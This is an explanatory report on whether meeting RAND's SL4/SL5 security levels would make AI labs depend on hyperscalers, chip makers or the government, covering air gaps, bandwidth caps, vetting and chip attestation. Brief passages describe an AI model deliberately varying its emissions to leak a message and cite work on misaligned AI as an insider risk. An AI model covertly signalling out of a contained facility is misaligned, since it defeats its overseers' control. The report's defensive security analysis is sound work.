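# Whether state-grade security makes AI labs dependent on large cloud companies

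## What is being protected, and who owns the machines

OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the world's most capable AI models, and they do much of that work on machines owned by Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other companies, some of which build competing models. Both labs also face calls to protect their models against the intelligence services of hostile states. That would involve securing buildings, networks, staff and chips that often belong to other companies. It could therefore make the labs more dependent on the few companies that have these things on a large scale. Whether it does depends first on what a thief would want to steal and whose work gives them access to it.

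### Model weights

A large AI model is a calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, slowly and at great expense, until the calculation gives useful answers. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

The standard work on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of a lab's spending on computing power, data and research. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so a thief would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model.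 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training technique helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once.

Besides saving money, a state that stole a model could use it without the lab's safeguards. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they watch for misuse. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the highest level of protection, noted that a thief can remove the safety training and that the lab no longer controls who uses the model or for what. Some of the models' abilities also matter directly to spies. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A state that stole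 a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies want these capabilities, though it concerns a different method. According to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the NSA and two other US agencies said in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were distilling American models. Distillation means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies named six firms and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. A distiller can get access as a customer, so a stronger data center would not keep it out.

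There is much less evidence of states stealing the weights themselves. RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both appeared online, which suggests that a spy agency was not responsible. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that states have not stolen weights.

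If China's own labs are catching up, stolen weights are worth less to it. Thiergart argues that its motive then shifts toward sabotage, because a setback of weeks or months could decide a close race. That is still a reason to keep intruders away from the machines, but it rests on a forecast, and the race may not take that form.

### Why encryption is not enough

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage and as they travel across a network, but it protects them much less while the model is running. To produce each word, a chip multiplies numbers that represent the user's text by the weights. If one weight is 0.5 and the incoming number is 4, the chip has to return 2. If the chip holds only an encrypted version of the weight, say 7,316, it will return 29,264, which is useless. Cryptographers have methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for a large model.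 So the weights must at some point be unencrypted inside the chip.

Confidential computing can reduce the exposure by decrypting data and code only inside a sealed part of the hardware, which hides them from the machine's operator while they are in use. Some exposure remains, and for a lab that serves millions of people, it recurs on every machine that answers them. If the lab rents those machines, it has to put its most valuable secret on hardware that someone else owns.

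The size of model files helps defenders. Leading models already took up terabytes in 2024, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or slow down than the theft of a design idea, which an engineer can memorize.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling something secure means little without specifying the attacker, so RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of operation each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which include a rough upper limit on the attacker's resources.

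| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organizations and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access |
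| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

State-grade security means SL4 or SL5 in RAND's definitions. An SL5 attacker has ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money as an SL4 attacker. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most SL4 operations, but only that one could "plausibly" claim the same for a system at SL5 against SL5 operations.

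RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 involve but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these views.

In 2024, RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist, and RAND expected that a lab would need help from the national security community to reach SL5. According to a later essay from the same line of work, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the priority operations of the most capable states. A draft standard for SL5 now exists, but a working data center that meets it is still some way off.

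### How far the labs have got

No lab publishes a certified security level. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were at about the end of SL2 and approaching SL3, that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart presented this as a personal judgement, since the labs had not made the information public.

The *Financial Times* published a newer estimate on December 4, 2026, in a report on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story.

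Anthropic's objection is fair about the exact grade, since an outsider cannot easily tell a good SL3 from a poor one. It matters less for the larger point, which Anthropic had already conceded. According to Faisal, the company said in an August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other leading developer was protected against them either.

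The two estimates, made a year and a half apart, are nearly the same. They suggest that neither lab has state-grade security today, from a cloud company or anyone else, so any dependence that SL4 or SL5 would create lies mostly in the future. Because different people made the estimates using different evidence, the similarity cannot show that the labs' security stayed the same in between.

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that they did it as part of a bug-hunting program, a measure RAND recommends from SL2 upward. The break-in is worrying because three people with a commercial AI model are far less capable than an intelligence agency.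 But it is limited evidence about the security of OpenAI's weights, since breaking into a company is only one step toward copying them.

IFP's essay argues that incentives keep labs from going further on security. A lab bears only a fraction of the harm that a theft could cause, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors do not. If that is right, labs will tend to choose suppliers on price, speed and capacity unless somebody insists on putting security first.

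### Who owns the machines

An independent lab, meaning one that is not part of a large cloud company, can buy what it needs from four kinds of supplier, which differ in how close they get to the weights.

The hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale. They usually control the site, the network, the machines and the software that manages them. All three also design AI chips and develop their own models. Google is the clearest example of an integrated firm because it trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centers.

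Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer and smaller, and mainly rent out AI chips. They also run the machines that hold the weights, but often in a building owned by another company, so the lab has to trust that company too.

A data center landlord leases out a building with power and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers. The landlord doesn't need a password to any machine, but its staff may hold keys to the doors and run the air conditioning. Attackers can exploit even the air conditioning. In one of many cases that RAND collected, thieves who exposed the financial information of 110 million customers of the retailer Target got into its network through the heating and cooling system.

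Chip makers, especially Nvidia, may have nobody on site. Their influence comes earlier, through the design of the chip and the code embedded in it. RAND's catalogue also includes an example of the risk of trusting a supplier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades had access to the secrets of dozens of countries that trusted its products.

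One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic, designs some of the chips Anthropic uses, owns part of Anthropic and competes with it.

### Who is responsible for what

A lab that rents machines shares the job of protecting them with the cloud company, an arrangement cloud companies call shared responsibility. If the lab stores its weights on rented servers, the cloud company has to guard the building, vet its technicians, destroy worn-out drives and maintain the software that keeps customers' work separate. The lab has to decide which of its employees may open the weight files, set the permissions correctly and update the programs it installs. If a technician walks out with a readable drive, the cloud company has failed. But the cloud company's physical security can't stop a stranger from stealing the weights by logging in with a password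 that a lab engineer left in public code.

How responsibility is split between a lab and its provider depends on the contract. A lab that leases an empty building is responsible for the servers and the network as well. A lab that builds its own site is also responsible for the guards, though it still buys the chips.

A small company benefits from this division. RAND lists a cloud provider's data center as the physical protection for SL1, and says organizations gain a variety of protections by using modern cloud services. At higher security levels, the lab also has to consider the risk from its supplier. By SL5, RAND wants hardware and software that the lab has developed internally or obtained from an "extremely reliable source". In the attack known as Storm-0558, for example, intruders got hold of a cryptographic key and used it to forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook, which let them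 enter accounts at dozens of organizations without the customers' passwords.

The boundary between the lab and the cloud company is hardest to draw at the running chip. The lab owns the weights, but while in use they are unencrypted on a machine that the cloud company administers. SL3 covers insiders, meaning people with authorized access, and specialists disagree about whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders.

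### Two questions about dependence

The first question is whether the security requirement changes whom a lab buys from. If a lab that needs SL4 can get it from a neocloud, in a leased building or at its own site, the requirement gives hyperscalers no special power over the lab. But there may be only two or three companies in the world that can provide that level of security.

The second question is whether owning everything from the chips to the building gives a company a security advantage that rivals cannot buy. Google can redesign its chips and change its guards' orders without negotiating with a supplier. This is convenient, but it is a lasting advantage only if no product or contract could give OpenAI or Anthropic equivalent protection.

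Existing deals are weak evidence on whether security makes labs dependent on cloud companies. A lab may rely on a cloud company for scarce chips and capital without relying on it for security, and it might have signed the same contract even if no foreign agency wanted its weights. A lab's promise to reach a certain RAND security level also doesn't establish how much protection its models need, because the levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker but don't specify which models need that much protection.

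## Buildings, networks and staff that state-grade security requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for SL5. An industry group called the SL5 Task Force published the draft in March. Security engineers from the leading labs, government specialists and data center landlords took part. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chiefs of OpenAI and of Fluidstack, a neocloud, among others, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse all of it. The group updated the web edition on June 4, and it is still version 0.1.

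The draft covers only what a lab has to start years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and hiring. It is meant to ensure that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and could switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes the attacker in RAND's definition of SL5, who might plant an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, break into the building, hack the network or pick up stray signals from the machines. It has no separate rules for SL4, which a supplier might reach with much less.

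The SL5 network that Thiergart and colleagues describe is meant for a lab whose models do much of its AI research, and the public cannot reach any part of it. A lab therefore cannot hold a model at SL5 and also offer it to customers over the internet, as ChatGPT and Claude are offered now. Serving customers would require a second copy of the weights on ordinary machines, and a thief would go after that copy. Any dependence that SL5 creates thus concerns the models a lab keeps for itself, and the much larger business of serving customers could stay where it is now.

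### A network with no outside connection

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Outside data, such as training text, first goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it for hidden attacks and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this screening reliably against a skilled attacker.

An air-gapped network can include several data centers and an office in San Francisco, linked by encrypted lines. Each line needs at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. One of the draft's main open questions is whether even this setup would withstand attacks by a state over long distances.

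The network contains weight enclaves, the only places where machines may handle the unencrypted weights of protected models. The lab decides which models are protected. Each enclave must fit in one physical facility and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, including any change to how a model trains, and researchers cannot open interactive coding sessions there. Experiments that an AI model writes and runs by itself take place outside the enclaves, on machines with few privileges.

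Under the single-facility rule, a lab that trains one model across several sites would have to stop doing so or carry data between the sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that training could work with the sites synchronizing this way once a day. The rule favors whoever can offer one very large site, and finding one depends more on land and electricity than on experience with security.

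### The bandwidth limit in numbers

The last line of defense is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the enclave. It works because model files are so big. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending one takes about 93 days at 1 million bits a second and about two and a half years at 100,000 bits a second. Separate hardware sets the speed, so even a thief who controlled every computer in the enclave could not raise it.

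These speeds are only examples, and the draft gives no number. Thiergart and colleagues let each organization choose a limit that suits its models and its attackers, and they list the right threshold as an open question. The corresponding rule in the SL5 Task Force's web edition has no figure either.

The choice is difficult because the simple calculation can be wrong in both directions, as the following cases show.

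| Theft of a one-terabyte model | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| The thief uses the whole link | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| The thief first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, at some cost in quality | 23 days | 7.6 months |
| The thief can hide in only a tenth of the traffic | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Ten enclaves hold the same model, and the thief takes a tenth of it from each | 9 days | 93 days |

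An SL5 attacker has years, so a 93-day transfer would do little to stop the theft unless somebody noticed the traffic. Stretching the transfer to two and a half years is a better defense, mainly because the model would be old by the time the attacker had all of it. The ten-enclave case matters for labs that rent machines in many places, because every site that holds the weights gives an attacker another route for getting them out. The lab would have to lower the cap on outgoing data at each site to get the same protection.

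A lower cap also leaves less capacity for legitimate traffic. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A public service with 100,000 people online at that rate would need 160 megabits a second, and at that speed a terabyte could leave the enclave in 14 hours. The 1-megabit cap therefore suits a research staff but would be nearly useless for a popular chatbot. A lab can save some capacity by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by doing more of the analysis inside.

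The bandwidth cap does not protect small secrets. A hundred pages of notes on a training method would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in two or three seconds. The cap also doesn't stop a person from walking out with a drive, so the building and the staff rules have to deal with that.

### Rooms built like intelligence facilities

Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms in which intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Everything on the SL5 network, including the researchers' desks, has to be in such a room, which the draft calls a Red Zone. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing and normally no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Sensors monitor the entrances and the interior. Where protected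 material is outside locked containers, guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

The rooms also have to keep signals in. Computers give off faint radio waves and draw power in patterns that can reveal what they are doing, so the draft requires shielding and separate power conditioning, and bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Machines that handle protected weights must also go into shielded racks that cut the power of an escaping signal by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues are concerned about eavesdroppers and also about an AI model that might deliberately vary its own emissions to send a message out.

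A racked AI machine needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, and every cable or pipe makes a hole that the builders have to protect. Thiergart and colleagues do not know yet whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks. How much of ICD 705 applies also depends on the threat, since a lab worried only about stolen weights needs less of it than one that also fears sabotage. These details could change the price a lot, but an existing server hall would very likely need major work to meet any version of the requirements. Under the draft, builders should design the shielding in from the start as far as they can.

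### Vetted staff and the two-person rule

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5. An ordinary employee at SenL-1 fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, signs a confidentiality agreement and is checked again every 18 months. At SenL-3, people also have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they also give notice of travel, and investigators interview them and their references. SenL-5, for custodians of the weights, adds close monitoring and restrictions on what a person may do after leaving, and repeats the checks every 13 months instead of 18.

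Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Visitors, suppliers and even SenL-4 staff need a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit. Thiergart and colleagues also want two authorized people present at all times. If that means day and night, each post needs more than four full-time employees to cover the 168 hours in a week, and two posts need more than eight, before holidays and illness. The two-person principle also applies to sensitive computer operations on the weights, and at least one of the people approving each operation has to be a custodian.

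Labs are already familiar with some of these measures. In October 2024 Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3 safeguards, the standard it now applies to its most powerful models. The plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to weights, assigning clearance levels to employees and sweeping its premises for listening devices. But in May 2025 it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Labs probably have furthest to go on staffing. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, restricts how closely an employer may monitor its staff, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much of the monitoring they describe would be feasible there.

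### Who could supply each part

The draft does not rate suppliers. Judging by what each kind of company already builds and runs, the work might divide like this:

| Requirement | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Landlord | The lab itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Runs some for governments, but its ordinary regions are online | Could build one for a single tenant | Supplies only the building | Could run one, and needs one in its offices anyway |
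| Outbound speed cap | Could install it | Could install it | No role | Could install it, and has to choose the limit |
| Enclave on one site | Has very large sites | Has large sites, often leased | Can build a large shell | Only if it leases or builds |
| Rooms to ICD 705 and shielded racks | Has experience from government work | Would need specialist builders | Could build to a tenant's specification | Would need specialist builders |
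| Vetted staff and two-person rule | Has cleared staff for government work | Would have to create a program | Can keep its own staff outside or under escort | Has to create a program for its researchers and custodians |

Hyperscalers have the advantage in buildings and staff, the two areas that take the longest to learn, but they have no monopoly on any area. A landlord is in a better position than it first appears, because the draft allows a tenant to seal off a room and escort anyone who enters. The landlord would still control the power and cooling, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how separate the power and cooling of different Red Zones should be.

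A lab cannot buy SL5 as a finished service. A hyperscaler could run most of the server hall, but the lab would still have to do much of the work. Its researchers have to work in their own Red Zones, and someone accountable to the lab has to decide which models need protection and what code may access them.

The draft also requires accelerator chips that can block access by the computer they are plugged into, and none of the four suppliers can add this feature to an existing chip.

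### Classified clouds and what they prove

The best argument for the hyperscalers is that they already do similar work for the US government. Amazon opened an isolated cloud region for top secret work in 2014, at first for the CIA, and another for secret work in 2017. Microsoft has regions at both levels. Google sells an air-gapped system that received US approval for both levels in 2024. In December 2022, the Pentagon awarded a contract for cloud services at every level of classification to these three companies and Oracle, but not to any neocloud.

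The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a companion to the March draft, bases SL5 on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Pentagon's standard for clouds that hold secret data. It changes some of IL6's selections and adds new controls. A company that runs an IL6 cloud has therefore already dealt with many of the basics, including some that the draft leaves out because they do not take years to prepare.

The labs' models reached classified networks through these companies. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon and the software company Palantir announced that agencies could use Claude in Palantir's IL6 environment, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* reports that such deployments have accelerated sharply since then and that models are now exposed to classified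 data, restricted networks and cleared personnel.

The labs do depend on cloud companies here, but for access to a customer. The government wanted its own secrets to stay on approved networks, and the labs needed a company that was already on them. Any protection for the labs' weights was a side effect and could not have helped much, because the labs also ran models for ordinary customers on ordinary machines, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. A classified region built to hold agencies' data and run their software might also lack the space, power or accelerators to train a leading model.

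A hyperscaler's ordinary cloud regions do not meet the SL5 draft either. Customers reach them over the internet, and many customers share the same buildings and networks. The operator's engineers can manage machines from elsewhere. The draft requires any system with network access to protected information to be in a Red Zone, so those engineers would need Red Zone offices, and any who entered the machine hall would need SenL-5 or an escort. A lab that keeps its weights in a normal Amazon or Google region may well have better everyday security than it would in a rented hall, but it would still lack most of what the draft requires.

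Everyone needs new or heavily rebuilt facilities, and a hyperscaler's advantage is that it has done related work before. That experience matters more if SL5 requires government approval, which the draft does not. Under the draft, the lab's chief security officer or a site manager certifies the rooms, and SenL-5 takes the place of a government clearance. If this is sufficient, a lab could meet SL5 in a leased building with guards and technicians it chooses itself, and a hyperscaler's existing accreditations would save time but not be essential.

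A lab's own certification and vetting may not be good enough. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a company that certifies its own rooms gives anyone meaningful assurance. They call private vetting "inherently limited" because an employer can search only the sources the law allows, and say that labs may need classified contracts or new legal powers to do better. Government contractors can also get NSA-certified encryption devices, which are a higher grade than the draft requires. Hyperscalers already have such relationships with the government, and this is the most plausible reason SL5 could lead a lab to rely on them.

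The government could also help a lab directly. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that this includes help with vetting personnel. IFP's essay proposes a national sprint toward SL5. If this help arrives, a lab could have its own staff vetted to a government standard wherever its machines are. For buildings and staff, then, the government is the supplier a lab would find hardest to replace. A cloud company's advantage depends on the government continuing to work through contractors it already knows.

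According to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by the AI safety training program MATS, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading labs. A mock-up can show how much an air gap slows researchers down, but it is a poor test of whether a full-size data center would keep out state attackers.

### What the labs have committed to

Few of these requirements appear in what the labs have promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and its latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. Since version 3.0, released on February 24 (Anthropic, 2026), the policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

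Anthropic includes RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry, not in its plans for itself, and includes SL5 in neither. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" when a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, and when models can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself. For the second case, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers and to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for threats. A lab could do both without reaching SL4.

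Anthropic's reason is that one careful company cannot make the industry safe. If it stopped to build defenses while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one, which leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. This seems right about state-grade security, except that Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it has fallen behind them. Either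 promise could require something like SL4, but Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough about its rivals to tell whether the conditions hold.

More concrete plans are in the separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of older targets, shows how its view of isolated networks changed during 2026. In February the company listed several possible research projects. One was a very small imitation of a research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls. Another was a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. In April it chose the imitation environment and a method for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, but not the vetting pilot.

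In May Anthropic moved the first phase from May 15 to September 30 to free people for more ordinary security improvements. It added that, after early discussions, it was "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. This is significant evidence because Anthropic had looked into the matter and would bear the consequences. But it was a first impression, and Anthropic said it would finish the study to get a firmer view.

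The October 19 update was more encouraging. Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the effect on productivity. It had listed the controls it would need and begun to implement them, and it planned to run models for inference (producing answers, as opposed to training) in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the corresponding physical controls, and it reported much less progress on rooms and guards than on the network. It has not published how much the isolation reduced productivity.

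On the same day it added goals for the physical security of data centers and what it calls platform security. It said both matter more as it builds more of its own data centers and uses more bare-metal machines, which a customer rents without the cloud company's usual layer of software. In this case, moving away from standard cloud services created the need for security work, rather than security needs leading the lab to a hyperscaler. It aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a wider list of improvements by July 1, 2027.

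Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, and its policy recommends SL4 to the industry at that point. But its own list of improvements is due about half a year later, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. A lab that followed the recommendation on this schedule would have no time to construct a building and would have to use whatever a supplier could offer quickly.

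OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework, which in its April 2025 version sorts dangerous abilities into two grades, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs security controls that meet a High standard, and OpenAI has treated some of its products as High in biology since July 2025. For Critical capability, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On paper this promise is firmer than Anthropic's plan, because it does not start from what competitors do. But OpenAI decides what the Critical standard will be, and it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither company's framework, in these versions, sets a date for reaching SL4 or SL5.

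## Security features in AI chips, and who gets them designed

An accelerator takes instructions from an ordinary processor in the same machine, called the host, which loads the model, passes on requests and collects the answers. On a rented machine, the cloud company's management software often runs on the host too. Unless the accelerator has special protection, whoever controls the host can read the accelerator's memory, including the weights. Guards and an air gap limit who can reach the host, but an SL5 attacker may get past both. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the accelerator itself to protect the weights, even from the host. Only the chip's designer can build in most of the features this requires.

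### What the SL5 draft asks of a chip

A lab that wants to run an encrypted model on an accelerator in a machine it does not trust must first verify that the accelerator is real, because an attacker could write a program that imitates one and collects the weights. The draft calls for the manufacturer to burn into each chip an identity key that an impostor program would not have, and for a key store inside the chip that the host cannot open.

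A real chip can still run corrupted firmware, the built-in code that controls it. Firmware operates all the other protections, so an attacker who could change it could switch them off. When the chip starts, it has to check that the manufacturer signed the firmware and reject any other version, even if the attacker fully controls the host. In a process called attestation, the chip also records a fingerprint of what it loaded and signs that record with a protected key. The lab can check the signature from anywhere, and can withhold the key to the weights unless the signature is valid.

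Once the chip decrypts the weights, they are in its memory, which the host computer can normally read directly (this is called direct memory access). The chip therefore has to be able to block the host's access in a way that the host cannot undo. It must do this before it decrypts anything, or a hacked host could copy the weights before access is blocked. It must also encrypt its results before it restores the host's access.

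A leading model is too big for one chip, so many accelerators hold parts of it and exchange data constantly. An attacker who attached a probe to a cable could record that traffic. The draft calls for accelerators to check each other's identity and encrypt everything they send one another.

The host still chooses what work the accelerator does. The draft's signed-code rule for weight enclaves covers even the operators, small programs that each carry out one step such as a multiplication. Signatures alone are not enough, because a hacked host could run approved operators in a harmful order. For example, one operator might copy a block of numbers, and another might send a finished answer to the host. If the host ran both on the block that holds the weights, it would receive the weights using only signed code.

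Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They see two promising remedies. The first is for the chip's firmware to check that the steps come in an approved order, as it does in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. The second is for the lab to fuse many steps into one larger program and verify that the program leaks nothing. The lab could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would probably take more engineering. Nobody has yet shown that either method would be practical for everything a lab does with its weights, such as training.

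Tamper protection defends against an attacker who has the chip in hand and, with the right equipment, could try to read the unencrypted weights in the compute cores. The draft calls for ways to detect tampering and suggests that the chip could erase its secrets in response. It also calls for protection during design and manufacture, because a hidden circuit added at the factory could bypass the chip's other security features. Before accepting a delivery, the lab should test a sample of the chips, for instance by trying to read protected memory from the host. This would catch a feature that doesn't work, but it could easily miss a well-hidden backdoor.

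Even if a chip has all these features, the lab still has to trust the chip's maker. Whoever holds the key that signs the firmware could in principle release a version that leaks the weights and still passes the check. So the features make a lab less dependent on the company that runs the machine and more dependent on the company behind the chip. Those are different companies when a lab rents an Nvidia GPU from Amazon, but when it rents a TPU from Google, Google fills both roles and also competes with the lab.

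### Why a lab has to ask years ahead

When engineers finish designing a chip, they send the layout to a factory, a step called tapeout. The factory makes the masks that print the circuits, and from then on the hardware is fixed. New firmware can repair some mistakes, but it cannot add a hardware feature such as a key store or an encryption engine, which has to wait for another design.

This happened to Nvidia's Grace, a host processor. According to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Nvidia locked the design before the chip architecture company Arm had fully ratified its standard for confidential computing, because getting Grace to market quickly was more important than waiting. A forum reply is a weak source, but Nvidia's own comparison of its processors confirms the outcome, listing confidential computing as supported on Grace's successor,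 Vera, but not on Grace.

Nvidia put its first Grace systems into full production in 2023 and had its first Vera systems in full production by August 2026, so the missed deadline caused a delay of about three years. The effect was large because Nvidia used Grace as the host in its biggest racks of Blackwell chips, the previous generation of accelerators.

OpenAI's first chip is an example of a fast project. When OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced it in October 2025, they had been working together for about 18 months. They planned to start installing it in the second half of 2026, at least 27 months after work began. A lab that started now and kept the same pace would have its first machines in the spring or summer of 2029, late in the SL5 Task Force's window of 2028 to 2029. Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question.

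The draft recommends that labs write these features into their purchase contracts and ask for them before the chip's architecture is settled. It warns that even a lab with plenty of money in 2028 could buy only what chip designers had already decided to make. To influence those decisions, the lab would have needed to act years earlier, for example by placing large orders or sending its engineers to work with a design team.

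### What the chips of 2026 offer

The main accelerators differ in how much they protect and in how far along the protection is.

| System | Protection the maker describes | Main shortfall against the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Built-in identity key, signed firmware and attestation | Needs a suitable Intel or AMD host; links between GPUs are unencrypted |
| Nvidia Blackwell in eight-GPU servers | The same, with encrypted links among up to eight GPUs | Still needs the host's protection; excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
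| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Encryption and attestation across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors | The lab still has to trust the host processors |
| Google TPUs in Private AI Compute, since 2024's Trillium | Only attested workloads, with no administrator access to them | Google built it for its own service, on proprietary hardware |
| Google TPU 8tx | Confidential inference for regulated companies and governments | Not yet available in mid-November 2026; suits only small-scale training |
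| Amazon Trainium with Nitro | Separate hardware that keeps Amazon's staff out of customers' machines | The protection centers on the host |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | Encrypted network links | Link encryption would not keep out a hacked host |

Nvidia has published the most detail. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how to protect a virtual machine, a sealed-off software computer that runs on the host. An Intel or AMD processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine sets up a shared encryption key with the GPU, encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area of memory, where the GPU collects it. Someone who controls the rest of the host sees only encrypted data. The GPU also blocks the usual debugging connection and limits the remote-maintenance computer found in most servers to basic information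 about the card's health.

The weak point is the virtual machine, which handles the data unencrypted. If an attacker breaks the Intel or AMD protection, the GPU cannot independently detect that the driver is no longer trustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues identify this gap in Blackwell, whose memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor. The draft recommends that the accelerator control both.

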